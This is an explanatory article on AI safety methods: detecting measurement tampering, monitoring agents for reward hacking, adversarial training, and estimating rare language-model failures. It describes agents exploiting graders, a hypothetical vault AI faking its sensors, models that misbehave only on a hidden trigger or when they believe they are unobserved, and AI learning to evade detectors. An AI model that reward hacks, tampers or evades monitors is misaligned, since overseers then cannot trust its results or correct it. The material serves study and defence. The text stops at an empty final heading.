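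Roger and colleagues also left a quarter of the hard kinds of actions out of training and tested the methods on them. The methods performed about as well on these as on the familiar actions. This is good evidence that they can generalise to new tricks, although the same people wrote both the old and new tricks. The scores also barely changed when the researchers replaced common programming words with random letters, which suggests that the models were mostly using patterns in the dataset rather than their knowledge of programming.

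In a further experiment, the researchers added a note to each story stating whether the auditor would find contradictions or other signs of tampering. The tampering probe then failed, apparently because it had learned to detect whether the auditor would notice something instead of whether tampering had occurred. A human simulator makes much the same mistake. Training the whole model from scratch on the contradictory examples worked better, and some versions scored between 0.90 and 0.95.

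The benchmark tests whether a method can recognise tampering without labels, but the tampering in it is not rare. Of the untrusted diamond programs, 10% are complete fakes and 15% have contradictory measurements. A real AI trained to get good measurements would have a reason to avoid contradictions, so these contradictory examples, which are the most useful, might disappear. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could stage partial tampering, or that developers could reduce the penalty for contradictory measurements and train a copy of the AI to tamper in a safe environment. They did not test their methods against an AI that was trying to evade them.

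### What later work has added

In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) reran the tampering probe and got higher scores, 0.985 on the diamond programs and 0.961 on the stories. They used the same method and suspect that the difference comes from random starting parameters and the order of the data. The higher scores therefore probably reflect variation between runs rather than progress.

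Their own method, ACE, does not use the measurements on untrusted examples, so it could be useful against an AI that never leaves traces of failed tampering. It trains two classifiers to give the right answers on the trusted examples, then finds the untrusted examples on which they already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently there. In the vault, one classifier should come to track the measurements and the other the diamond. ACE scored within 0.01 of the tampering probe on the diamond programs and did much better than the simple baselines on the stories, though the probe scored higher on both.

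However, the user has to set the minimum share of examples on which ACE's classifiers should disagree. Daniels and colleagues set it at 10%, about the actual share of fakes. If only 20 of the 20,000 programs were fakes, this setting would push the classifiers to disagree on about 2,000 programs, almost none of them fakes. A minimum of 0.1% would be right for 20 fakes, but it would leave the classifiers very few examples from which to learn the difference. In tests on images and text, a version with the minimum set at 50% did poorly when the true share was lower. The classifiers can also disagree about something irrelevant while both fit the trusted data.

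There is still no exact test for whether a problem has the structure these methods need. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a later post from the team behind the benchmark, calls this the approach's main weakness. A method may work on one dataset because failed tampering leaves traces there, and the owner may have no way to tell whether it also leaves traces in the vault.

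By 2026, researchers could also study tampering by AI agents instead of writing every example themselves. Tampering is one form of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) collected 3,632 records of agents exploiting flaws in 331 computer environments. GPT-5.4 rated how suspicious each of these records looked, along with 2,352 legitimate runs. With the agent's reasoning visible, its AUROC was 0.97, and it caught 82% of exploits at a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of legitimate runs. With only the actions and their results visible, its AUROC fell to 0.92, and the share of exploits it caught at the same false-flag rate fell to 44%.

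A smaller test had much worse results. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model the task, the agent's record of its run and the reported outcome, but no independent record of what had happened on the computer. The model missed 65% of the reward hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the other runs. The sample was only 40 runs, so these figures are rough. They are also hard to compare with the results from *Terminal Wrench*, because such datasets differ in their labels, formats and scoring. *RH-Detect* (2026) addresses this problem by converting parts of eleven datasets to a common form.

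Both results are a reason to collect evidence that the agent does not control. For *BenchShield*, this evidence includes the grader's source code, which shows what kinds of cheating could affect the score, and a separate record of whether an attempt did affect it. The vault's owner would also want records of what each device did, stored where the vault's AI cannot change them.

### Adversarial training

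All these methods depend on someone choosing useful examples in advance. Adversarial training instead uses the model's own failures to choose them, in a repeated loop:

1. Search for an input on which the current model fails. The searcher can be a person or another AI, and a *catastrophe detector*, a program that marks an output as catastrophic or not, can check the results.
2. Find out what the model should have done.
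3. Add the input and the right answer to the training data, and train the model on them.
4. Search again, because the new model may fail in different places.

The loop makes up for the tiny weight of rare cases in the average loss, because developers can give the failures they find a fixed share *w* of the total:

(1 − w) × (average loss on ordinary examples) + w × (average loss on failures found)

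If *w* is 10%, a type of failure that made up one example in a million now counts 100,000 times as much. Someone could edit photographs until the model that counts animals' legs gets one wrong, then train it on thousands of pictures of three-legged dogs. The model would very likely learn to count the legs on dogs like these.

Whether the model would also count the legs on a seven-legged spider depends on its inductive bias. It may have learned to count, or it may have learned a special rule for dogs. The developers can find out by keeping a whole type of failure out of the loop and testing the model on it afterwards. Testing only on new examples of the types already in the loop would not show which one the model learned.

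Evidence suggests that language models' safety training often generalises too narrowly. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) found that combining several techniques for getting a model to produce harmful text can succeed even when the model resists each technique alone. Twenty known techniques make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so developers who train against them one at a time leave most combinations uncovered.

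*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that searches before release regularly miss failures that appear later. It cites a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Determined searchers can therefore still find many failures in models that companies have already released. The count is not a failure rate, however, and we cannot tell from it what the models would have done without adversarial training. The review recommends larger-scale adversarial training, better searches and new training methods.

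The loop also needs a concrete input that makes the model fail, and some inputs are much easier to recognise than to produce. Hubinger and colleagues mention the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes one multiplication, but finding the pair is far harder. If a model behaved badly only when it saw the correct factors, a searcher who didn't have them could never trigger the failure. The vault may have a similar problem if its AI tampers only when it sees evidence of a real theft, and nobody can fake that evidence convincingly.

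Like a clean test record, the loop depends on someone recognising the failures. If tampering is counted as a success, more rounds of training may make it more common.

A tampering detector could help, but it may not be enough. In the earlier example, where the search favoured actions that corrupted the camera's memory, 49 out of 50 good pictures were false. A detector that caught 98% of the false pictures and approved every honest one would still leave about one false picture for each honest one. If the search then favoured plans that the detector approved, it might find more of the kinds of tampering the detector misses.

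A reader of *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* objects that training an AI against a detector teaches it to avoid detection as well as to avoid tampering. The reader argues that a clever enough AI will find avoiding detection more rewarding. Defenders of the approach hope that tampering will always look different inside the model, however well the AI hides it from people. The benchmark cannot settle this disagreement because its examples are fixed and do not adapt to the detector.

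After the search stops finding failures, the model may still fail on inputs that the search cannot reach. In principle, developers could train a model to have a lower estimated failure rate without finding a failing input, but they would first need a reliable estimate of that rate, which may be far too low to observe.

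## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

When a model passes every test, the rule of three gives only an upper limit on its failure rate, and a limit of one in a billion requires three billion tests without a failure. To estimate the rate itself, an assessor can deliberately make failures more common and then correct the estimate for that, or measure something that happens often and extrapolate from its trend to the failure rate.

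*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) calls this task *low probability estimation*. The task is to estimate how likely a model is to fail on a random input from an exactly specified distribution. A program, such as a catastrophe detector, marks each output as a failure or not.

### Importance sampling

In plain sampling, the assessor runs the model on *n* random inputs and divides the number of failures by *n*. If the true rate is *p*, the typical relative error is

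√((1 − p) / (np))

Estimating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ with a relative error of 10% takes about 10¹¹ runs, or about three years at a thousand runs a second.

*Importance sampling* draws the inputs from a different distribution, the *proposal*, in which failures are more common. Each failure then counts for less, in proportion to how much more often the proposal produces it. Let P(x) be the original probability of input *x*, Q(x) its probability under the proposal, and f(x) 1 if the model fails on *x* and 0 otherwise. The estimate from *n* samples is

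(1/n) × [f(x₁)P(x₁)/Q(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)P(xₙ)/Q(xₙ)]

The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the sample's *weight*. Since *x* is drawn with probability Q(x), the Q(x) cancels in the expected value, leaving the sum of P(x)f(x), which is the true failure rate. This works only if the proposal gives some probability to every input that can cause a failure.

For example, a fair coin lands heads thirty times in a row with probability 0.93 × 10⁻⁹. To estimate this probability, the assessor can toss a coin that lands heads 92.6% of the time. Thirty heads then come up in 10% of series, and each of these series gets a weight of 0.93 × 10⁻⁹ / 0.1 = 9.3 × 10⁻⁹. If 90 out of 900 series are all heads, the estimate is 90/900 × 9.3 × 10⁻⁹, or 0.93 × 10⁻⁹. The typical relative error is √(0.9 / (900 × 0.1)) = 10%, which would take about 10¹¹ series to reach with the fair coin.

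The weights are equal here because there is only one way to get thirty heads. A real model may fail on many inputs with very different weights, and a few large weights can dominate the estimate. A common check is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is 90 for 90 equal weights, but falls to about 4 if one of them is raised to equal the sum of the other 89.

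The best possible proposal would produce only failures, in their original proportions. Every weight would then equal the true failure rate, so one sample would be enough. But the assessor would already have to know the failure rate to build this proposal.

### A confident underestimate

Now suppose the event is thirty identical tosses, either all heads or all tails. Its true probability is now 1.86 × 10⁻⁹. The weighted coin produces thirty tails only about once in 10³⁴ series, so in practice the assessor never sees it. The assessor still sees about 90 series of thirty heads and still reports 0.93 × 10⁻⁹, half the true value, with an estimated error of 10%.

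The effective sample size does not reveal the problem, because it uses only the failures the assessor has seen. The formula is still right on average, but only because one series in 10³⁴ would have an enormous weight.

The error can be much larger. Suppose the vault's AI can fake the picture either by placing a screen in front of the camera or by corrupting the camera's memory. If 99% of fakes come from corrupted memory, but the assessor's proposal makes only screens more common, the estimate will be 100 times too low.

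A second proposal, built differently, may reveal a route to failure that the first one missed. The assessor can also use plain sampling to check an easier version of the event. For example, ten identical tosses occur in about one of every 500 series of ten, and about half of those series would be all tails. This check helps only if the easier failures happen in the same ways as the rare ones.

### Wu and Hilton's experiment

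Wu and Hilton tested several methods in cases where they could find the true answer by brute force. They used three small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one, two and four layers. These models read a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and give every token in their vocabulary a score, or *logit*, for how likely it is to come next. In this experiment the models always output the token with the highest logit, so the only randomness was in the input.

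The researchers used eight input distributions, each producing sequences of 21 to 34 tokens. These included hexadecimal characters, English words, Spanish text, Python code ending in a colon, and a prompt that paired letters with words beginning with them. The researchers drew the token at each position independently, so the English inputs were jumbles of words. They developed their methods on four distributions and finalised the methods before testing on the other four.

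For each model and distribution, they ran 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, to find how often the model output each token. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Two combinations of model and distribution had fewer than 256 tokens in this range, so they used all of them. The reference figures are rough at the lower end, since a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times.

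Each estimation method had a budget of roughly 2¹⁶, or 65,536, runs of the model. Plain sampling would usually find no examples of a target token with that budget. Two of the methods use importance sampling:

- *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* (ITGIS) calculates how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit, using gradients. It makes the helpful tokens more common, samples new inputs, and repeats the calculation. It still chooses each position independently, so it can miss cases in which two tokens matter only in combination.
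- *Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* (MHIS) takes a random walk through the inputs. It changes one token at a time and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that favours inputs with a high target logit. Wu and Hilton adapted the way it proposes changes from a method for finding *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

The other two methods use *activation extrapolation*. They fit a probability distribution to the model's activations or logits on ordinary inputs, then calculate how often that distribution would produce the target token. They do not need an input that makes the model produce the token.

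- *Gaussian Logit Difference* (GLD), a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and extends the curve to the point where the gap closes.
- *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) takes the activations from just before the model computes its logits and splits them into two uncorrelated parts. It then assumes that the parts are independent, so that any first part could occur with any second part. The 65,536 samples therefore give about 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of combinations in which the target has the highest logit.

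QLD resembles estimating flood risk from separate records of tides and storm surges. A thousand tides and a thousand surges make a million combinations, some of them worse than any flood on record. But the estimate will be too low if the highest tides tend to come with the largest surges.

The researchers scored each estimate *q* of a true probability *p* with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the loss penalises underestimates more heavily. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

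| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, beat QLD, which beat GLD, and GLD was barely better than a constant guess. A different error measure gave the same ranking. ITGIS became less accurate as the models grew, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. These results are averages, and the errors differed greatly between distributions. With the four-layer model, MHIS had a lower error than ITGIS on the letter-and-word prompts (0.55 against 2.30) but a higher one on the Spanish text (2.19 against 1.66).

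Even the best average loss is about as bad as that from always guessing ten times too high. The averages also make the methods look somewhat better than they are. Before scoring each estimate, Wu and Hilton adjusted it with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other target tokens, partly because the loss is undefined for an estimate of zero. Someone assessing a real model would not have those probabilities.

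QLD improved with many more samples, but levelled off at a worse score than the sampling methods achieved. The independence assumption is probably at fault, because more samples would have removed an error due to chance. QLD's advantage over plain sampling also depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the rare output. In an idealised case with an even split, QLD needs about p^(−1/2) samples to find any examples of an output with probability p, or about 32,000 when p is 10⁻⁹. If one part alone determines the output, QLD has no advantage.

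Despite these results, Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling only works if the samples include inputs that cause the failure. They imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability, about 10⁻⁷⁷.

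The methods also differ in how developers could use them in training. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate means finding failures and training on them, which is essentially adversarial training. Lowering an estimate based on activations does not require a failing input, but training might lower that estimate by making the two parts less independent, without making the failure rarer.

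Predicting a single token is far from the behaviour that worries people, which may involve long plans and many actions. Developers could also just block a dangerous token. In the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton point out that the event whose probability is estimated can be more complicated, such as another model's verdict that a program contains a bug, but they did not test such events. They also say that more advanced sampling methods might have outperformed theirs, but they did not try these because they were more interested in methods that do not need to find a failure.

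### Rare answers to a fixed question

A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it calculates, so it can give a safe answer to the same question many times and then a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models trained to refuse harmful requests on 313 such requests, without any jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

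To estimate these rates with fewer samples, they sampled answers from a less safe version of the same model, which served as the proposal. To make this version, they compared the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, then removed part of that direction while the model wrote its answer. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

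Long answers make the weights hard to control. If the altered model gives each of 300 tokens a probability only 2% higher than the original does, the answer's weight is about 1/380. Angell and colleagues therefore let the altered model write the beginning of the answer and the original model finish it, because the probabilities of the later tokens then cancel. They also blended the two models' probabilities. They used 10% of the requests to choose the strength of the alteration, the blend and the switching point automatically. A stronger alteration produces harmful answers more often but also makes the weights more uneven.

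With 1,000 samples per request, the method's estimates mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 plain samples. Across the tests, it reportedly needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. It also worked for hallucination and sycophancy in two models, and its advantage was larger when the behaviour was rarer.

This comparison left out every request with no harmful answer among its 10,000 plain samples. It therefore barely tests estimates far below one in 10,000, although the method produced some as low as 5 × 10⁻¹². Such a low estimate could be right, or the altered model could have missed the original's most likely way of failing.

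### Approaching the failure in steps

An assessor can also work towards a rare event gradually, if they can measure how close an output is to it. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied a small model that writes children's stories. They gave it the beginning of a story about a rhinoceros and estimated how often the continuation would have an extreme readability score, such as one that suits a university student. They also studied continuations to which the model gave unusually high or low probabilities.

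The method starts with one story, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours the unusual quality being sought. The method strengthens this preference in ten steps, then combines the stories from all the steps and reweights them to recover the original probabilities. It used roughly 400 million generated tokens, about as many as 4.2 million plain samples, and could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could.

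Such a walk can get stuck among similar stories, so Dorman and colleagues compared separate walks and discarded stages where the walks disagreed. When they recalculated the results using only the first half of each stage, some estimates in the far tails changed by nearly 100%, and they consider these correct only to the nearest order of magnitude. Some of the rare stories were mostly one repeated syllable. The model gave them fairly high probabilities, even though they were unlike anything in its training data.

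*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) illustrates how much such estimates can depend on the measure of progress toward the event. In one comparison, average estimates ranged from 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ across the different internal layers and settings used to measure progress. With one setting, 5% of runs gave an estimate of zero. Reporting the share of zero estimates is useful because an average doesn't show how many runs never reached the event.

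*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a prompt causes an extremely long or repetitive response. The method needs only a model's answers, so the researchers could test commercial models. It tries 1,000 random prompts, keeps the worst 10%, generates variations that are at least as bad, and repeats. The estimate is 0.1 raised to the number of completed steps, multiplied by the share of the final group that reaches the target.

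For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the worst 10% of prompts produced responses of at least 878 tokens. The next two steps raised the threshold to 1,719 and then 8,118. In the final group, 33.5% of responses reached the target of 20,000, so the estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 3.35 × 10⁻⁴

This took 3,700 responses. Plain sampling would have produced only about one response that long in the same number. In four tests on other models, the average of five runs agreed with plain sampling. Eshra and colleagues do not claim accuracy for events much rarer than those tested.

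Estimating a failure rate in steps works only if near-failures resemble failures. The method suits long responses, because a prompt that produces 8,000 tokens is probably similar to one that produces 20,000. It doesn't work if a model behaves perfectly unless the prompt contains one exact phrase, because no prompt without that phrase is measurably closer to triggering the failure than any other. The vault has a similar problem if plans for perfect tampering do not resemble plans for clumsy tampering.

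### Extending a trend

Instead of sampling the rare failure, Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, measure how often related models fail and extrapolate. They took Qwen 3 4B and a version of it with the refusal direction removed, and blended their logits:

blended logits = α × (original logits) + (1 − α) × (altered logits)

At α = 0 the model is the altered version, which often complies with harmful requests, and at α = 1 it is the original. In experiments, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as α rose, once the rate was below 50%. If the model complies 10% of the time at α = 0.4 and 1% at α = 0.6, each increase of 0.2 divides the rate by ten, so the predicted rate for the original model is 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

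Pernice and Aranguri tested their method on requests that the original model had never complied with in 100 attempts. They checked how well the predictions separated requests the model complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never complied with. Their method did as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers, and it beat importance sampling. However, their version of importance sampling sampled directly from the altered model, without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues had found useful.

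A good ranking does not guarantee accurate rates, and the straight line is only an observed pattern. The procedure uses at most 100 answers for each value of α and stops when none of the answers at some value comply. Suppose the original model also fails one time in 1,000 for a reason unrelated to refusal. In the example above, the line would flatten near that rate, but the assessor would probably stop before noticing and predict a total failure rate about ten times too low.

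Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a test set of queries to a larger set. Each query has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The larger set will usually contain a query with a higher probability than any in the test set, and the researchers forecast the highest. They convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the larger set.

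For example, suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10^(−4.5) among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, the highest probability will be about one in 2,400 among 10,000 queries and about one in 340 among 100,000.

The main experiments used requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. To save compute, most experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with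 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

A smaller experiment sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst elicitation probability would exceed one half. Forecasting from only ten scores makes the result sensitive to which queries are in the test set, and a small set may not reach the part of the tail where the line fits.

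Besides the risk from the worst query, small risks across many queries can add up. If each of 500,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, and their forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

### What each estimate depends on

The table compares the methods. In some cases the input is rare, and in others an unusual answer to a fixed input is.

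| Method | What is rare | Access needed | Main assumption | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Input | Gradients and exact input probabilities | The proposal covers every important route to the failure | A few weights dominate, or two proposals disagree |
| Activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) | Input | Activations or logits | The fitted curve or the independence assumption holds in the tail | Errors on known rates persist with more samples |
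| Sampling from an altered model (Angell and colleagues) | Answer | Model weights and token probabilities | The altered model fails in the same ways as the original | Uneven weights, or disagreement with plain sampling |
| Rewriting in steps (Dorman and colleagues) | Answer | Ability to continue a partial text | A graded score leads to the rare texts | Separate walks disagree, or longer runs change the result |
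| Varying prompts in steps (Eshra and colleagues) | Input | Answers only | Near-failures lead to failures | Repeated runs disagree |
| Blending two models (Pernice and Aranguri) | Answer | Logits of both models | The logarithm of the rate stays on a straight line | The measured points curve |
| Forecasting the worst query (Jones and colleagues) | Input with a high failure rate | Repeated answers or token probabilities | The highest scores follow a line, and use resembles testing | A new test set changes the forecast |

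The absence of warning signs is only weak evidence that an estimate is right, because two proposal distributions can miss the same route to failure, and a fitted trend can change just beyond the last measured point. The safest check is to apply the method to failures of the same kind that are common enough to count directly, though its accuracy on those may not carry over to the rare ones.

All the methods also depend on recognising failures. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, and the true failure rate is one in a billion. Even perfect sampling would estimate the rate at about one in 10,000, because it would measure how often the judge flags an answer. In the vault, a judge that sees only the screen would make the opposite mistake and miss every convincing fake.

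### An estimate holds for one distribution

A failure rate depends on both the model and the distribution of inputs. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such differences, but direct sampling confirmed the general effect. In 100 attempts per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer at least once for 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings.

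Eshra and colleagues found a similar dependence. They generated prompts, mostly odd strings of words, from the vocabulary of a separate small model. Using a different model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by a factor of more than 50. The researchers warn that their figures are for comparing models under the same conditions and do not estimate how often a failure will happen in use.

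The forecasts by Jones and colleagues extrapolate from past queries to a larger number of similar ones, so they don't account for changes in the kinds of queries a model receives. Users may find new applications, and attackers may change their prompts when the old ones fail.

Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the failure rate on a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input that could occur in use. As with test results, if no input is more than *k* times as common in use as in that distribution, the failure rate in use is at most *k* times the estimate. The method could even cover a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, provided the distribution includes inputs that the model cannot distinguish from real use. The definition of failure would have to be strict enough that random inputs do not meet it by accident.

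But a wide distribution makes each realistic situation extremely rare. If a real theft is 10¹² times as common in use as in the wide distribution, keeping the failure rate in use below one in a million requires an estimated failure rate below 10⁻¹⁸ on the wide distribution. The rarest outputs in Wu and Hilton's experiment had probabilities a billion times higher, and the best methods were still often wrong by a large factor. An importance sampler would also have to find at least one input on which the vault tampers, which may be impossible if testers cannot imitate a real theft. An estimate based on the network's internal structure would not need such an input.

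## Estimating rare failures from the network's structure

The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate how often a network fails without having to find any failures. A network's parameters determine its output for every input, so the parameters and the input distribution together determine the failure rate. Someone who understood the network's computation well enough could deduce that rate, much as you can calculate the probability of thirty heads in a row without tossing a coin. An estimate deduced this way is called a *mechanistic estimate*.

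### Training against the estimate

The proposal starts with a model M and a catastrophe detector C, which outputs 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 for any other. The detector can itself be a neural network, so developers can treat the two as one larger network that takes an input *x* and outputs C(M(x)). They want to know its average output over an input distribution D:

P(catastrophe) = E[C(M(x))], for x drawn from D

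Training then adjusts D to raise this number and M to lower it. Unlike in adversarial training, the searcher only has to find a distribution that gives failing inputs some small probability, as long as the estimator can detect that probability.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. Testers could show it forged newspapers from 2032, but a capable model might notice a mistake, such as the wrong president. If the testers randomised the president's name and other details they can't predict, a tiny share of the forgeries would be convincing. Suppose the model has three neurons that each check one such detail, and it misbehaves when all three fire. An estimator that found this structure could assign a probability to all three firing, even if no forged newspaper had ever made them do so. Training could then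 remove the behaviour.

The Alignment Research Center assumes that running the detector on every action the model takes in use, though simpler, would be too slow. The detector may be a weaker AI that needs far more time than the model, since it might question the model about each part of a plan and run its own experiments. In an emergency, there may also be no safe action to fall back on when the detector flags the model's choice.

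A rough estimate is enough. Catastrophic plans are complicated, so a well-intentioned model would almost never produce one by accident, while a model waiting for a chance to cause harm will occasionally misjudge whether it is being tested and produce one. If the true rates were 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻¹⁵, an estimator wrong by a factor of a million could still distinguish the two models.

In the SmartVault, the detector would be whatever the owner uses to recognise tampering. It would miss nearly all skilful tampering, but the Alignment Research Center suggests that even a skilled robber or AI "might get caught one-in-a-trillion times". If the vault tampers on one night in 1,000 and the detector catches one case in a trillion, the rate of detected tampering is 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻¹⁵ per night. The owner will almost certainly never see such a night, but could still estimate the rate with a good enough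 estimator and lower it through training. If training made tampering a thousand times rarer, the estimate would fall to 10⁻¹⁸, and the owner would have improved the vault without any examples of sophisticated tampering.

However, the estimate would fall just as far if the vault tampered as often as before and the detector caught it a thousand times less often. Both changes give the same estimate, so the result depends on which is easier for training to make. If the detector has no chance of catching some trick, the estimate for that trick is zero from the start, and training cannot lower it. As in sampling, false alarms can outweigh real detections in the estimate, because even one per billion honest nights would be a million times the rate of detected tampering. The Center hopes to strengthen the detector by also checking whether an action looks harmless for the usual internal reasons.

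### Multiplying the conditions

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, from late 2025, illustrates how an estimator could arrive at a rate like 10⁻¹⁸. Suppose the detector's structure shows that it fires only when three conditions hold at once, and the structure of the model and the input distribution shows that the conditions are independent. Each holds for one input in a million. A million samples for each condition, or three million in all, are enough for a rough estimate of the three rates, and multiplying them gives

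10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Plain sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case. The estimate from three million samples, one million per condition, is very rough because each million contains only one example of its condition on average. With 100 million samples per condition, the typical error would be about 10% for each rate and 17% for their product.

If the conditions always occur together, the true rate is 10⁻⁶ and the product is too low by a factor of a trillion. This mistake is fairly easy to catch, because any sample that meets one condition would meet all three. A weaker connection is harder to notice. If the second condition holds in one of every 1,000 cases where the first does, and the third in one of every 1,000 cases where both do, the true rate is 10⁻¹², a million times the product. But three million samples would most likely include none that met even two of the conditions.

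The network's structure can reveal a connection that samples miss. Take a circuit that outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1, where each *x* is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The output is 1 only when all three inputs are 1, which has probability 1/8. Multiplying the 1/4 probabilities of the two pairs gives 1/16, which is too low because x₂ belongs to both pairs. An estimator that tracks where each value came from can correct this mistake without running the circuit.

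Real networks would require far more complicated explanations than this, and the Alignment Research Center does not expect people to understand them. An explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, but an algorithm would use it to calculate the estimate. Most other research on how neural networks work internally aims for partial explanations that a person can follow.

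### Gaussian propagation

A simple way to estimate a network's behaviour without running it is to describe the activations at each layer by a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, in many dimensions. Such a curve needs only the mean of each activation and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far the two vary together. The calculation goes through the network in order:

1. Start with the means μ and covariances Σ of the inputs.
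2. A layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W. The new means are Wμ and the new covariances are WΣWᵀ, and this step is exact if μ and Σ are.
3. The layer then applies an activation function, commonly ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The result is no longer Gaussian. Calculate its means and covariances, and continue with the Gaussian that has the same ones.
4. Repeat for each layer, then read the probability of a catastrophe from the last one.

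Step 3 loses information, and the loss can be severe in the tails. Suppose a neuron's input follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After ReLU, the mean is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.58. No output is negative, but the Gaussian with this mean and standard deviation puts about 25% of its probability below zero. The true chance of an output above 4 is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, while the Gaussian gives 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, roughly 90,000 times too low. In a wide network, the next layer adds up the outputs of many neurons, which often brings the distribution closer to a Gaussian again, but a rare catastrophe may depend on just a few of those neurons.

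The method also keeps no record of how the network computed each value. The Alignment Research Center describes a two-layer network built around a complicated function *h*, which outputs 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest, with no pattern that the estimator can find. The first layer outputs both *x* and *h*(*x*). The second computes *h*(*x*) again from *x* and outputs 1 if the two values agree. They always agree, so the network always outputs 1, but layer-by-layer estimation treats the two values as independent and estimates the probability of a 1 as 0.5. If the network had to pass 40 such checks to output 1, each with a different function, it would still always output 1, but the estimate would be 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

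An estimator could avoid this by detecting that both layers compute the same function and treating h(x) as a single coin toss. This requires describing the activations of all the layers together, which creates another difficulty. If the description includes combinations of activations that no input could produce, a network that checks its own activations for consistency will seem to fail checks that it always passes. If the description includes only combinations that real inputs produce, the estimate is an exact failure rate for some set of real inputs, so it can be above zero only if that set contains a failing input.

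For example, suppose a function has N possible inputs. It is equally likely to output 0 for all of them or to output 1 for exactly one and 0 for the rest, and nobody can feasibly tell which. A reasonable estimate of its average output is 1/(2N), but if the function is 0 everywhere, no set of real inputs has that average. The Center suggests working with summary quantities, such as means and correlations, without requiring any actual distribution to match them all.

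### The matching sampling principle

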